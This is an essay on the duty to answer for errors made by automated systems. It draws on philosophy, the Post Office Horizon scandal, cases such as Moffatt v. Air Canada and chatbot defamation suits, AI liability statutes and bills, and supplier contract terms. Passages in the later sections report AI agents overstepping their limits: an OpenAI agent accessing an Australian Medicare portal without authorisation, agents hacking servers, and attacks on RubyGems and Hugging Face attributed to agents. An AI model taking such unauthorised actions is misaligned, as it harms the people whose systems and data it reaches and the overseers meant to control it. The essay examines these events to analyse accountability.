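Evidence of this kind shows whether people honour a duty to answer and what makes them more or less likely to, but it doesn't directly show whether they have that duty. The participant who passed on an unfair choice escaped much of the punishment, but the people who lost money could still reasonably ask why she passed it on. If managers in some firms put more of the responsibility on ALEX-3, it doesn't follow that ALEX-3 owes anyone an account.

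Published research on how human approvers behave can change what an account of an error has to contain. A council that put an approver in place ten years ago might reasonably have said that it expected her to catch mistakes. Now that the research is available, a council that calls its automated assistant a colleague, gives the adviser 20 seconds per reply and never measures how many errors she catches can't easily claim that it had no way of knowing she might miss some.

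The evidence bears more directly on the duty itself if duties to answer depend on social practice and so could shrink when people stop expecting organisations to answer for their software. Surveys of managers would be a poor way to find out whether this had happened, because managers would have to do the answering, and the expectations of tenants, applicants and customers matter at least as much. Even so, roughly three quarters of the leaders in the Wharton survey named somebody inside the company that used the system. They disagreed about who in the company should handle the complaint, but few wanted to send it to the vendor.

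Which employee is to blame matters less to the person affected than to the employees themselves. Entrepreneur repeats an account from a vice president of a firm that sells employee-monitoring software, about an employee at a large American retailer who used AI to automate emails to customers. A mistake in the instructions caused the system to send false notices of refunds and cancellations to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The employee, the manager and the risk team could spend months arguing about whose mistake it was, but a customer who received one of those emails can write to the retailer in the meantime.

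## How the duty to answer ends

The duty to answer can end in three ways. The party that owes the account can discharge the duty by giving an adequate one, or the person owed the account can release that party by letting the matter go. The duty can also lapse when changed circumstances leave nothing for anyone to owe. Otherwise it remains unmet, although someone else may have inherited it. When a customer writes to the retailer, a refund, a paragraph from a chatbot or a letter from a director could each look like the end of the matter even if the duty is still unmet.

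### What an adequate answer contains

Suppose a council director writes to the tenant. She confirms that the assistant gave the wrong limit and that the council chose to publish it. She explains that the council wanted tenants to get help in the evenings and that its staff tested the assistant on everyday questions but not on deadlines. She accepts that they should have tested it on deadlines too, apologises, and offers to hear the appeal.

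Some answers need only part of this. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (Tigard, 2021) summarises the philosopher Michael McKenna's description of responsibility as a conversation. A justification, an excuse or an acknowledgement can each be a proper reply to a challenge, so a council with a complete excuse needn't admit a fault. When the facts are clear, the short answer that Kiener allows might be "I did my best, but I failed, and that failure was beyond my control."

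The answer has to be honest. Kropf (2026), in *Should Care Robots Answer?*, requires an explanation to be sincere and to appeal to standards that other people could broadly accept. A patient who explains that she hurt someone because hurting people is fun may be sincere, but she fails the second requirement. A nurse who injures a patient and says only that he has no idea how it happened has probably not said enough. If he adds that he didn't mean to do it and is sorry, many people would stop blaming him. By the same test, a soothing but false reason would not end the council's duty, even if the tenant believed it. Once the council has given a full and honest answer, the duty ends whether or not she accepts it.

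Repair is usually a separate duty, but an apology is hard to believe if the council could reopen the appeal and won't. Hatherall and Sethi (2025), in *Exploring expert and public perceptions of answerability*, found that people often also need answers about what an autonomous system will do in future, and how an organisation's values affect that, before they find the system trustworthy. The tenant might reasonably want to know whether the assistant still gives out deadlines.

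### When the system explains itself

If the tenant asks the assistant why it told her 60 days, its reply won't contain the council's reasons, but it may help her find the old page. Even that is uncertain, because a language model generates a new explanation when asked, and that explanation may not describe how it produced the earlier reply.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2020) gives two reasons for wanting AI that people can explain. Someone who acts on a system's advice needs to know what she is doing, and the people she affects can rightly ask her why she did it. A judge who lengthens a sentence because software recommended it, and can't explain the recommendation, doesn't adequately know what she is doing and can't properly answer the person she sentenced. Coeckelbergh thinks the explanations a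 system produces should help a human being give that answer. In his view, the judge has to explain what matters to the person asking, but she doesn't have to recount every calculation, since people rarely give or expect complete causal histories. He suggests that developers ask people in advance what kinds of explanation they would need.

Tigard thinks that something is lost when people can question only the humans behind a device. He worries that technology cuts people off from understanding what happens around them, which he calls the severance problem. He proposes "technological answerability", a device's capacity to recognise a person's demand for an answer and respond to it. An elderly woman whose lights dim could ask her robotic assistant why, and be told that she sleeps better when night-time conditions start at 19:00. A music app could disclose that it recommended a record because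 the label paid for a promotion.

Such replies are quick, and more useful to most people than a technical report. But if the woman objects to having her lights dimmed at seven, she needs to speak to whoever chose the schedule. The listener who learns about the promotion still doesn't know why the company thinks it fair to sell recommendations. Tigard accepts that machines lack human reasons and warns that devices that answer might deceive people. He says only that some devices might benefit from being able to answer.

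Kropf goes further, using the example of a care robot called NAO that reveals something private about Tom, a nursing home resident, while leading a group discussion. Kropf argues that Tom can properly demand an explanation from the robot, though nobody can hold it accountable as they would a person. The priorities that guide its behaviour work somewhat like reasons, and he thinks that questioning only the designers would ignore what the robot itself contributed. He concedes that current robots can be sincere only in the minimal sense that their outputs reliably reflect the processes that guide them.

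That would help Tom find out which stored information the robot used. He would still have to ask the home why it let a machine with access to residents' confidences lead the discussion. Treating the robot as answerable in Kropf's sense therefore gives Tom another source of information, but everyone who already owed him an account still owes him one.

Apologies and promises are harder for a system to supply. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that chatbots can produce only rote apologies because they lack the capacities that apologising requires. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* makes a related argument about statements and promises, which commit a speaker to a particular listener. The paper holds that when a chatbot produces one, there is no committed speaker, and treating the chatbot as somebody's proxy doesn't supply one. If the council's assistant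 tells the tenant that it will reopen her appeal, she may have nobody to hold to that promise. The council could change this by announcing that it will honour whatever the assistant promises about appeals, but she would then be relying on the council's commitment.

A team at Edinburgh has tried to give software a role in answering without relying on it alone. The main example in *Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems* (Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues, 2023) is a real patient, Kathryn, whose hospital stopped her opioid medication because of a computed addiction risk score. Prescriptions for her sick dogs were listed under her name, which raised the score. She had no obvious person to ask, because the hospital used another company's product and that company received data from the state, pharmacies and other healthcare providers.

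The proposed chatbot would lead her through three stages. It would first explain the decision and let her correct the facts behind it, contacting staff or even the developers if it lacked an answer. She could then ask the hospital to change the decision. Finally, she could seek a remedy, such as money or a promise to fix the algorithm. The chatbot would pass messages along, but she and the hospital's representatives would decide whether to restart treatment.

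This is a sensible division of work. The chatbot can show Kathryn the dogs' prescriptions, and the hospital has to explain why it stopped treating her based on a score, without checking the record with her. But in the team's demonstration, the hospital corrects the mistake and offers a remedy that she accepts. A hospital that never responds would be a harder test, because a polite chatbot could make it easier to ignore her. This work is part of the University of Edinburgh's *Making Systems Answer* project, which has since produced a handbook for organisations and describes the tool only as something that might help fill some of the gaps.

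### Two late answers

Organisations have sometimes taken years to give an answer. From 1999 the UK Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Faults in the system made accounts show shortfalls that didn't exist, and the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. Many subpostmasters who rang the helpline recalled being told that nobody else was having such problems.

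In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024. In January 2024 a Fujitsu director apologised and told MPs that the company had a moral obligation to contribute to compensation. None of this removed the Post Office's own duty to explain why it had trusted Horizon's figures and why it kept prosecuting people after others had questioned those figures.

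The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams came closer to obtaining that explanation because it could compel executives and engineers to give evidence in public, although several senior witnesses said they hadn't known or couldn't remember. The first volume of its final report, published in July 2025, covered the human cost and compensation and left the causes for later. In it, the inquiry also asked the government, the Post Office and Fujitsu to plan a programme of restorative justice, which can bring people who were harmed together with those responsible. A subpostmaster who has been compensated and had her conviction quashed may still be waiting for someone to explain why she was wrongly convicted.

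The delay was much shorter in a 2026 case. In June, one of OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, told the Australian government on 10 September, and later said its response had not been good enough.

Kiener describes the duty to answer as a duty to respond when asked, but the Australian government couldn't ask about access it hadn't heard of. In such cases, whoever owes the account has to begin by telling the other party that something happened. OpenAI couldn't report the access before discovering it, so for June and July it needs to explain why it didn't notice. It could have reported the access in August, but it took between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August it found out. Calling this not good enough acknowledges a failure, but a full account also needs to explain why OpenAI delayed and why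 the agent was able to reach the portal. If the agent saw anyone's personal records, those people have their own claims, which OpenAI can't settle by satisfying the government.

### Who can release the council

Walton holds that only the party owed an account can release anyone from giving it. If the tenant releases the council, she gives up only her own claim, so nine other tenants who got the same wrong deadline could still demand answers.

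The council might try to obtain her release in advance, with a box that she has to tick before using the assistant. By ticking it she gives up any right to an explanation of errors. But she doesn't yet know what will go wrong, what it will cost her or whether anyone was careless, and she may have no other way to ask the council about her appeal. If the council later relies on the box to stay silent, its duty is unmet. A volunteer who spends an afternoon testing an experimental assistant is in a different position. If she understands that nobody will explain individual mistakes, and can easily decline, she has released the developers from explaining ordinary ones, though hardly from explaining a danger they hid from her. (What such a clause does in court is a separate matter.)

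Suppose instead that the council offers to hear the late appeal only if the tenant agrees to ask nothing more. She signs because she could lose her home. She has stopped asking, but the council still owes her an answer, because it made her give up her questions to get a hearing it ought to have given her anyway. Something similar happened in some Horizon cases, where the Post Office would drop a theft charge if the subpostmaster admitted false accounting and didn't blame Horizon. If the council had instead restored the appeal first and then offered the tenant £500 to close the matter, she could freely accept and release it from its duty to answer.

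Payment without an explanation does not end the duty to answer unless the person knowingly accepts the money in place of an answer. In December 2019, 555 claimants settled their civil case against the Post Office for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal and funding costs. The settlement ended the lawsuit but included no explanation of why the Post Office had acted as it did, and campaigners kept pressing for a public inquiry.

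If the tenant dies before the council replies, she can't hear its answer or release it from the duty to give one. Taken strictly, Walton's rule would then mean that the council owes her an answer forever. More plausibly, her daughter inherits the claim, and the daughter may also have her own if she lost her home too. Kiener gives the dead child's parents the right to question the lorry driver, and Coeckelbergh allows others to demand explanations on behalf of people who can't do so themselves. The council can meet the inherited claim, or the daughter can release the council from it, but the council will never have given the tenant the answer it owed her. Three of the 39 people whose convictions the Court of Appeal quashed in 2021 had already died.

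The council may also disappear. If it merges with a neighbour, the new authority inherits the duty along with the files and staff, and can explain the old council's reasons and apologise as its successor. If the manager who chose the assistant dies, his own duty lapses, though the council's continues. His estate can pay his debts, but his heirs can't answer for a decision they had no part in. A company's duty also lapses if it dissolves without a successor, but its former directors still owe whatever they owed personally. If they closed the company to avoid questions, that includes an explanation of the closure.

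Lastly, suppose that ten years ago the assistant told a resident the wrong bin day, and he had to wait a week for the next collection. If this ever gave him a claim, it has surely lapsed without his releasing anyone, because the inconvenience is over and an account would do nothing for him. Time alone doesn't end a claim, as the Horizon cases show, and organisations are poor judges of which of their own errors are trivial. But this example, like the dissolved company, shows that Walton's rule is wrong if it implies that only a release or an adequate answer can end a duty, even if it is right about who may grant the release.

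### A duty that nobody can perform

Walton also holds that an account stays due when nobody can give it. The principle that "ought" implies "can" threatens this claim. If $x$ ought to do $\varphi$ at time $t$, then $x$ must be able to do $\varphi$ at $t$:

$$\text{Ought}_t(x,\varphi) \rightarrow \text{Can}_t(x,\varphi)$$

It follows that someone who can't do something has no duty to do it. Suppose the officials who chose the assistant have died, the council has lost its records, and nobody can work out why they chose it. By this principle, nobody now has a duty to give the tenant those reasons.

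The principle doesn't affect most unanswered complaints, because the organisation could answer and doesn't. It would be more troubling if people could escape a duty by making themselves unable to perform it. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (1984) imagined a man who promises at noon to meet a friend at six, but goes to a film at five, too far away to get back in time. It seems odd that going to the film should end his obligation. A defender of the principle can say that he breached it by going, and that he now ought to apologise. A similar reply is enough for the tenant if the council deleted its records to avoid questions, because the council wronged her by deleting them and can still explain the deletion.

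A duty to answer can survive even when someone is unable to meet it through no fault of their own. A bankrupt borrower who can't repay a loan this year still owes the money, unless the law has cancelled the debt. The lender still has a claim, even though the borrower can't be expected to pay now. If he comes into money, the lender can ask for repayment without making a new agreement. In the same way, if the council's lost records turn up, the tenant can ask about them and the council can't treat her question as closed. Until then, the next best thing the council can do is tell her what it knows, admit what it has lost and accept that she deserved better.

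This reply works only while there is still someone who could owe the answer. If the borrower dies with no estate, the lender has lost his money but has no debtor. Likewise, if the council dissolves without a successor and everyone who made the decision has died, the tenant may still have suffered a wrong that nobody ever explained, but no one is left to owe her an answer. The duty to answer can therefore survive refusal, delay and lost records, but it ends when everyone who could bear it is gone.

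### Making an account reachable

A council can do a good deal before an error to make an answer possible afterwards. In *Building Answerable AI*, Walton describes an arrangement in which the people who shape an action remain answerable for it together and the affected party can reach them. He claims that it will organise itself under six conditions:

| Condition | Walton's reason | What it might mean for the council |
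|---|---|---|
| Shared stakes | People answer only where the outcome reaches them too | The council bears a cost when a tenant gets a wrong deadline |
| Legibility | Nobody can answer for what isn't visible as someone's doing | The tenant can see who chose the assistant and its pages |
| Proximity | The demand has to reach the person who can respond | Complaints go to a named officer and not back to the assistant |
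| Repeated play | A habit of answering forms when people expect to be asked again | The same officers hear from tenants and advisers year after year |
| Exit rights | An account from someone who couldn't walk away is submission | The contractor can leave an arrangement it can't defend |
| Backstop enforcement | A strong party can otherwise refuse | An ombudsman or court can require a reply |

Walton would build these conditions into software so that people set the standards and answer for them, while machines do the work in between. The software would offer no ordinary way to send an output that nobody had accepted, much as a form can require a signature. He compares this to removing a hazard from a factory instead of asking workers to watch out for it. But an adviser with 20 seconds for each reply could sign every one without judging whether it was right.

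Walton draws the six conditions from research on how communities manage shared resources, how cooperation evolves and how people avoid arbitrary power, but leaves the argument that answerability needs each of them to a later article. Some look doubtful for the tenant, who may appeal only once in her life and stands to lose her home, while the officer who replies to her stands to lose very little. The last two conditions also seem to conflict. Walton treats enforcement as a supplement for when voluntary answering fails. But witnesses at the Horizon inquiry had no right to walk away, and if an account given without that right is only submission, it is unclear what enforcement could obtain for the people who need it.

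## How courts and legislatures assign responsibility for automated errors

When an organisation won't answer for an error, the person it harmed can sometimes take it to court. Judges had to decide how delegation affects a duty long before anyone delegated tasks to software. In the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), Lord Sumption traces one line of cases back to 1861. Courts mainly decide who pays, so their rulings can't settle who must account for an error, but they do show how far a party keeps its duty when it hires someone else to do the work.

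### How delegators stay liable

Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job. Lord Sumption explains that the employer pays as a matter of public policy, although it has committed no wrong itself and may not even have owed the injured person the duty that the employee broke. Courts have extended the rule to people whose position resembles an employee's, but never to truly independent contractors.

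If a housing officer had carelessly told the tenant 60 days, the council might be vicariously liable, meaning it would have to pay for his mistake. This rule is less useful to her when the answer came from an automated assistant. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by somebody else, and a program can't commit one, so she would have to find a person whose carelessness led to the reply. If that person worked for the contractor, the council would not be vicariously liable.

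*Woodland* concerned a different rule, the duty to ensure that someone else takes care. In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson in Essex and suffered a serious brain injury. The council had not employed the teacher or the lifeguard, who were supplied by a contractor it had hired to provide the lessons. The Supreme Court nevertheless allowed her claim to go ahead, because the council may have had a duty to ensure that whoever taught her took care. In 2015 a High Court judge found the teacher and the lifeguard negligent and held the council liable.

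Lawyers call this a non-delegable duty, which is slightly misleading, because the council was free to delegate the lessons. In Lord Sumption's words, "the duty itself remains the defendant's". This is close to the debtor argument for persistence, but he treats such duties as exceptions to the ordinary law of negligence. Leaving aside cases about special hazards, he gives them five features:

1. The injured person is especially vulnerable or depends on the defendant for protection, as a patient or a child does.
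2. An earlier relationship placed her in the defendant's care and gave it a duty to protect her, as well as a duty not to harm her.
3. She has no control over whether the defendant does the work itself or hires someone.
4. The defendant has handed over part of its protective duty, along with the care and control that go with it.
5. The contractor was careless in that very task and not in something incidental.

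The tenant would struggle to meet the conditions on this list, because she depends on the council for her deadline but is not in its care as a child is in a school's. Another of Lord Sumption's points might help her more. He said that a body also remains responsible when a statute requires it to perform a function and it entrusts the work to someone else. If a statute made the council itself responsible for telling tenants about appeals, it would still be responsible after hiring a contractor.

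The rule's limits also match the narrow version of the persistence claim fairly well. An education authority that only had to arrange and pay for transport to school was not liable for a taxi firm's careless driving, though it could have been liable for choosing the firm carelessly. The same reasoning applies to a council that leaves advice on appeals to an independent charity.

According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, treats a program as an instrument of its user rather than a legal agent. A company therefore can't claim that its software acted outside the scope of its assigned work, as an employer sometimes can about an employee. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, an "electronic agent" can also bind its user to a contract that no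 human reviewed.

| Rule | What stays with the delegator | What the injured person still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | The cost of somebody else's wrong | That an employee, or someone in a similar position, committed a wrong |
| Non-delegable duty | Its own duty to ensure that others take care | That it had such a duty and that the delegate was careless |
| Software as an instrument | The act it performed by using the software | Usually that the user was careless or meant to do harm |

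Treating software as an instrument prevents people from blaming an error on the software's own choice, but it doesn't prove that anyone was at fault. For example, a driver can't say her car chose to swerve, but if a hidden defect made it swerve, the person it hit may be unable to show that she drove carelessly.

### The airline's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal applied similar reasoning to a chatbot. Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died in Ontario, to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page on the site, where the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel.

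Moffatt bought a flight out for C$794.98 and a flight back for C$845.38, and applied for the refund on 17 November. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still didn't give the refund, so Moffatt brought a small claim in British Columbia.

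Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought this amounted to suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity argument was Rivers' reading of the airline's unexplained denial, though Dickinson Wright attributes it to Air Canada. Rivers answered that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

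To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found the duty in the relationship between a business and its customer. On carelessness, the airline argued that the correct policy was elsewhere on its site. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another. On reliance, he accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute knowing the full fare would apply.

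He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (The itemised fares and taxes in the decision actually give damages of $670.88. Rivers made two slips of $10 in adding them up, both in the airline's favour.)

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, carries little weight as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that it came from a tribunal that handles small claims informally, not from a court. In an email to a list of private lawyers, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers, the tribunal member, did not have to decide what a careful operator would have done. The airline also relied on contract terms without producing them, so the decision leaves open whether better drafting would have protected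 it. Sookman (2024) sees the ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

Even so, Rivers' reasoning fits the tenant's case. If the council replied that the 28-day limit was on another page, she could say she had no way of knowing which page to trust. But the council wasn't selling her anything, so she would need another basis for the duty of care. She might also have to show that her appeal had some chance of succeeding, since missing a hopeless appeal would have done her little harm.

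### False statements about people

Moffatt relied on a false statement. Defamation law instead protects the person a false statement is about, who may never have used the system. Courts have reached different results when an AI system produced the statement.

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint that a gun-rights group had filed in court. The summary it produced falsely included an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the judge ruled for the company without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the accusation as fact, because he had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, had access to the real complaint and soon found that the summary was false. She also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, and Walters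 accepted that he had suffered no actual loss.

OpenAI's warnings helped its defence, but Air Canada's link to the correct policy did not. Part of the difference is that Moffatt believed the chatbot and bought tickets, whereas Riehl checked and published nothing. But it is uncomfortable that OpenAI's warnings to Riehl helped defeat a claim by Walters, who had never agreed to accept the risk. Walters could still ask OpenAI to explain the error.

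Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted on X that the campaign group Campact lived on taxpayers' money. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court treated the post as xAI's own statement and issued an interim order barring the company from repeating it. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI summary, shown above search results, which wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. The installer says that customers cancelled contracts as a result.

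Jeffery Battle, an aerospace specialist, sued Microsoft in 2023 because its Bing search engine had merged his biography with that of a convicted man who had almost the same name. In 2024, a federal judge sent the claim to private arbitration under terms Battle had accepted as a Microsoft user, so no public ruling settled whether Microsoft had defamed him.

### Statutes and bills on autonomous systems

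California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. It bars them from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The final Assembly vote on the bill was 78 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*).

AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted by itself, but it doesn't create a new right to compensation. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban narrow but targeted. Defendants can still offer any other defence, including evidence that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. In Hart and Honoré's terms, the legislature has refused to let a machine's choice break the causal connection. But it has left open half of the argument for a responsibility gap, because a developer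 can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its system did. Courts will have to distinguish that argument from the forbidden claim that the AI made the decision by itself.

The law departs from the no-dilution claim when it divides damages. Damages are a fixed sum, so evidence of other people's fault can reduce what one defendant has to pay. In California, a defendant at fault for 20 per cent of an accident generally pays only 20 per cent of the damages for pain and suffering, and that share can fall if a jury finds that another company contributed. Paying a smaller share doesn't reduce how much the defendant could explain about its own conduct.

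The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier to claim compensation for certain kinds of harm. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for damage from a defective product even if they were not careless. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either one once the claimant shows that it is likely. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

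The directive would not help the tenant, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, although member states can restrict this defence. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to help people sue over carelessness involving AI, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

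In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy responded to hacking by AI agents with a more severe proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, to operators that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, what their agent could do and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block violations.

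A lot depends on whose recklessness counts. For a person, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a risk, which a prosecutor can't easily show that an agent did. Hawley's own account, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, is clearer because he refers to companies that design agents recklessly and users who deploy them recklessly. Under that version, a court would examine the decision to build or use the agent, which is also the decision a delegator must account for under the persistence claim.

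Hawley has also joined Senator Dick Durbin in introducing the AI LEAD Act. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* explains that it would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims over them. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reports a House draft of 7 October with a similar aim of making developers easier to sue. (Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes, is a different bill despite its name.)

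### Contracts that move the cost

While legislators try to make AI companies pay, some of those companies are writing contracts that pass the cost to their customers. Meta's new terms for businesses make customers "solely responsible" for its AI features and the resulting content, according to the National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. Meta's separate terms for business AI include an indemnity, which requires a customer to cover Meta's costs, including lawyers' fees, if someone sues Meta over that customer's use of its Business Agents.

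Meta postponed the new terms from 30 October to 20 November 2026. The Rio Times' *What Meta's New Terms Actually Say* reports that courts in Oslo and São Paulo suspended all or part of the terms for the organisations that had sued. Those disputes concerned Meta's use of publishers' websites, not its AI's mistakes.

Other suppliers use similar language. Sanity's *AI Credits Terms of Service* (2026) makes subscribers to the company's software "solely responsible" for checking what its AI produces and for anything they do based on it. OpenAI revised its terms for businesses on ChatGPT in November 2026. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that a business now gives up certain claims related to its own AI agent on the service.

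Clauses like these mostly concern the companies that agree to them. Suppose the tenant wins £20,000 from the council, and the contractor has promised to cover the council's losses up to a cap of £5,000. The council pays her £20,000, recovers £5,000 and bears the other £15,000. The cap, which she never agreed to, does not reduce what she receives. Lord Blackburn explained in 1881, in a passage that Lord Sumption quotes, that someone with a duty can bargain for an indemnity from a contractor but "cannot thereby relieve himself from liability to those injured".

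Contract terms can indirectly weaken the claim of someone who never agreed to them. Anthropic's terms for schools require a school to warn its users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. A pupil who reads that warning hasn't signed away any rights, but may find it harder to persuade a court that relying on the answer was reasonable. If the business that deployed the AI can't afford to pay, an injured customer may have to sue the supplier. The supplier's contract with the business doesn't bind her, but she still has to prove a case against a company she never dealt with.

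### When the law leaves nobody to pay

None of these rules guarantees that every injured person can recover money. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation and allows civil claims for losses of at least $5,000. Dickinson Wright points out that a company whose agent broke into a server may not have known about the break-in or intended it. The server's owner may suffer a large loss and still have no claim under the Act. The owner could argue that the company was careless, but would need to show what safeguards were reasonable and that they would have prevented the break-in.

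It can also be hard to prove whose agent caused the harm. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a registry of shared software, to pause new signups. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents because some package names contained "oai" and the code looked machine-written. OpenAI said it was investigating. These clues may justify asking OpenAI for an explanation, but a court would probably want stronger evidence before ordering it to pay damages.

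Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Those suits may show how far existing law reaches.

The existence claim is therefore false for legal liability. A tenant who suffers a purely financial loss, cannot prove carelessness or faces a bankrupt defendant may receive nothing. Legislators have reasons to accept some of these gaps. Lord Sumption warns against placing unreasonable financial burdens on critical public services, and unlimited liability for every incorrect statement might lead a council to stop giving advice. Neither reason applies strongly to a letter explaining what the council did.

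### Paying and answering

Moffatt won the claim against Air Canada but never learned why its chatbot had promised a refund that the airline didn't offer. An Air Canada representative's email conceded that the chatbot's words were misleading, but didn't explain who had checked the chatbot or why the airline had trusted it to explain fare rules. The tribunal didn't need to find out, because Air Canada's failure to explain made the claim easier to win.

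Settlements often end a claim before anyone has to explain the error in detail. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A Meta executive apologised publicly and said he was trying to understand how it had happened. The two sides settled in August without disclosing any payment, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. Other people whom the chatbot had described falsely still had no full public explanation.

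*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 at which Senator Hawley argued that companies that make faulty products have to pay for the harm. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead called for companies and the government to disclose more about incidents and safeguards. A company could meet either demand without meeting the other, for example by paying every claim while keeping its records private.

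Disclosure comes closer to giving an answer, but it isn't always addressed to the person who was harmed. OpenAI has responded to the nonprofit's lawsuit partly by pointing to its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, which can help the public understand what the agents did. But someone whose data an agent reached may still want to know why OpenAI exposed her to that risk.

Some laws require an explanation to the person affected. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whose mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her personal data to reach its result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. However, the operator could provide this explanation without saying why it thought the assessment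 was a fair way to choose customers.

Other laws make it safer to apologise. In British Columbia, where Moffatt brought the claim, the Apology Act of 2006 prevents courts from treating an apology as an admission of fault, so Air Canada could have apologised without weakening its defence. But the Act doesn't protect everything a company says about an error. If Air Canada had also explained that nobody had tested the chatbot on bereavement fares, Moffatt could probably have used that explanation as evidence against the airline.
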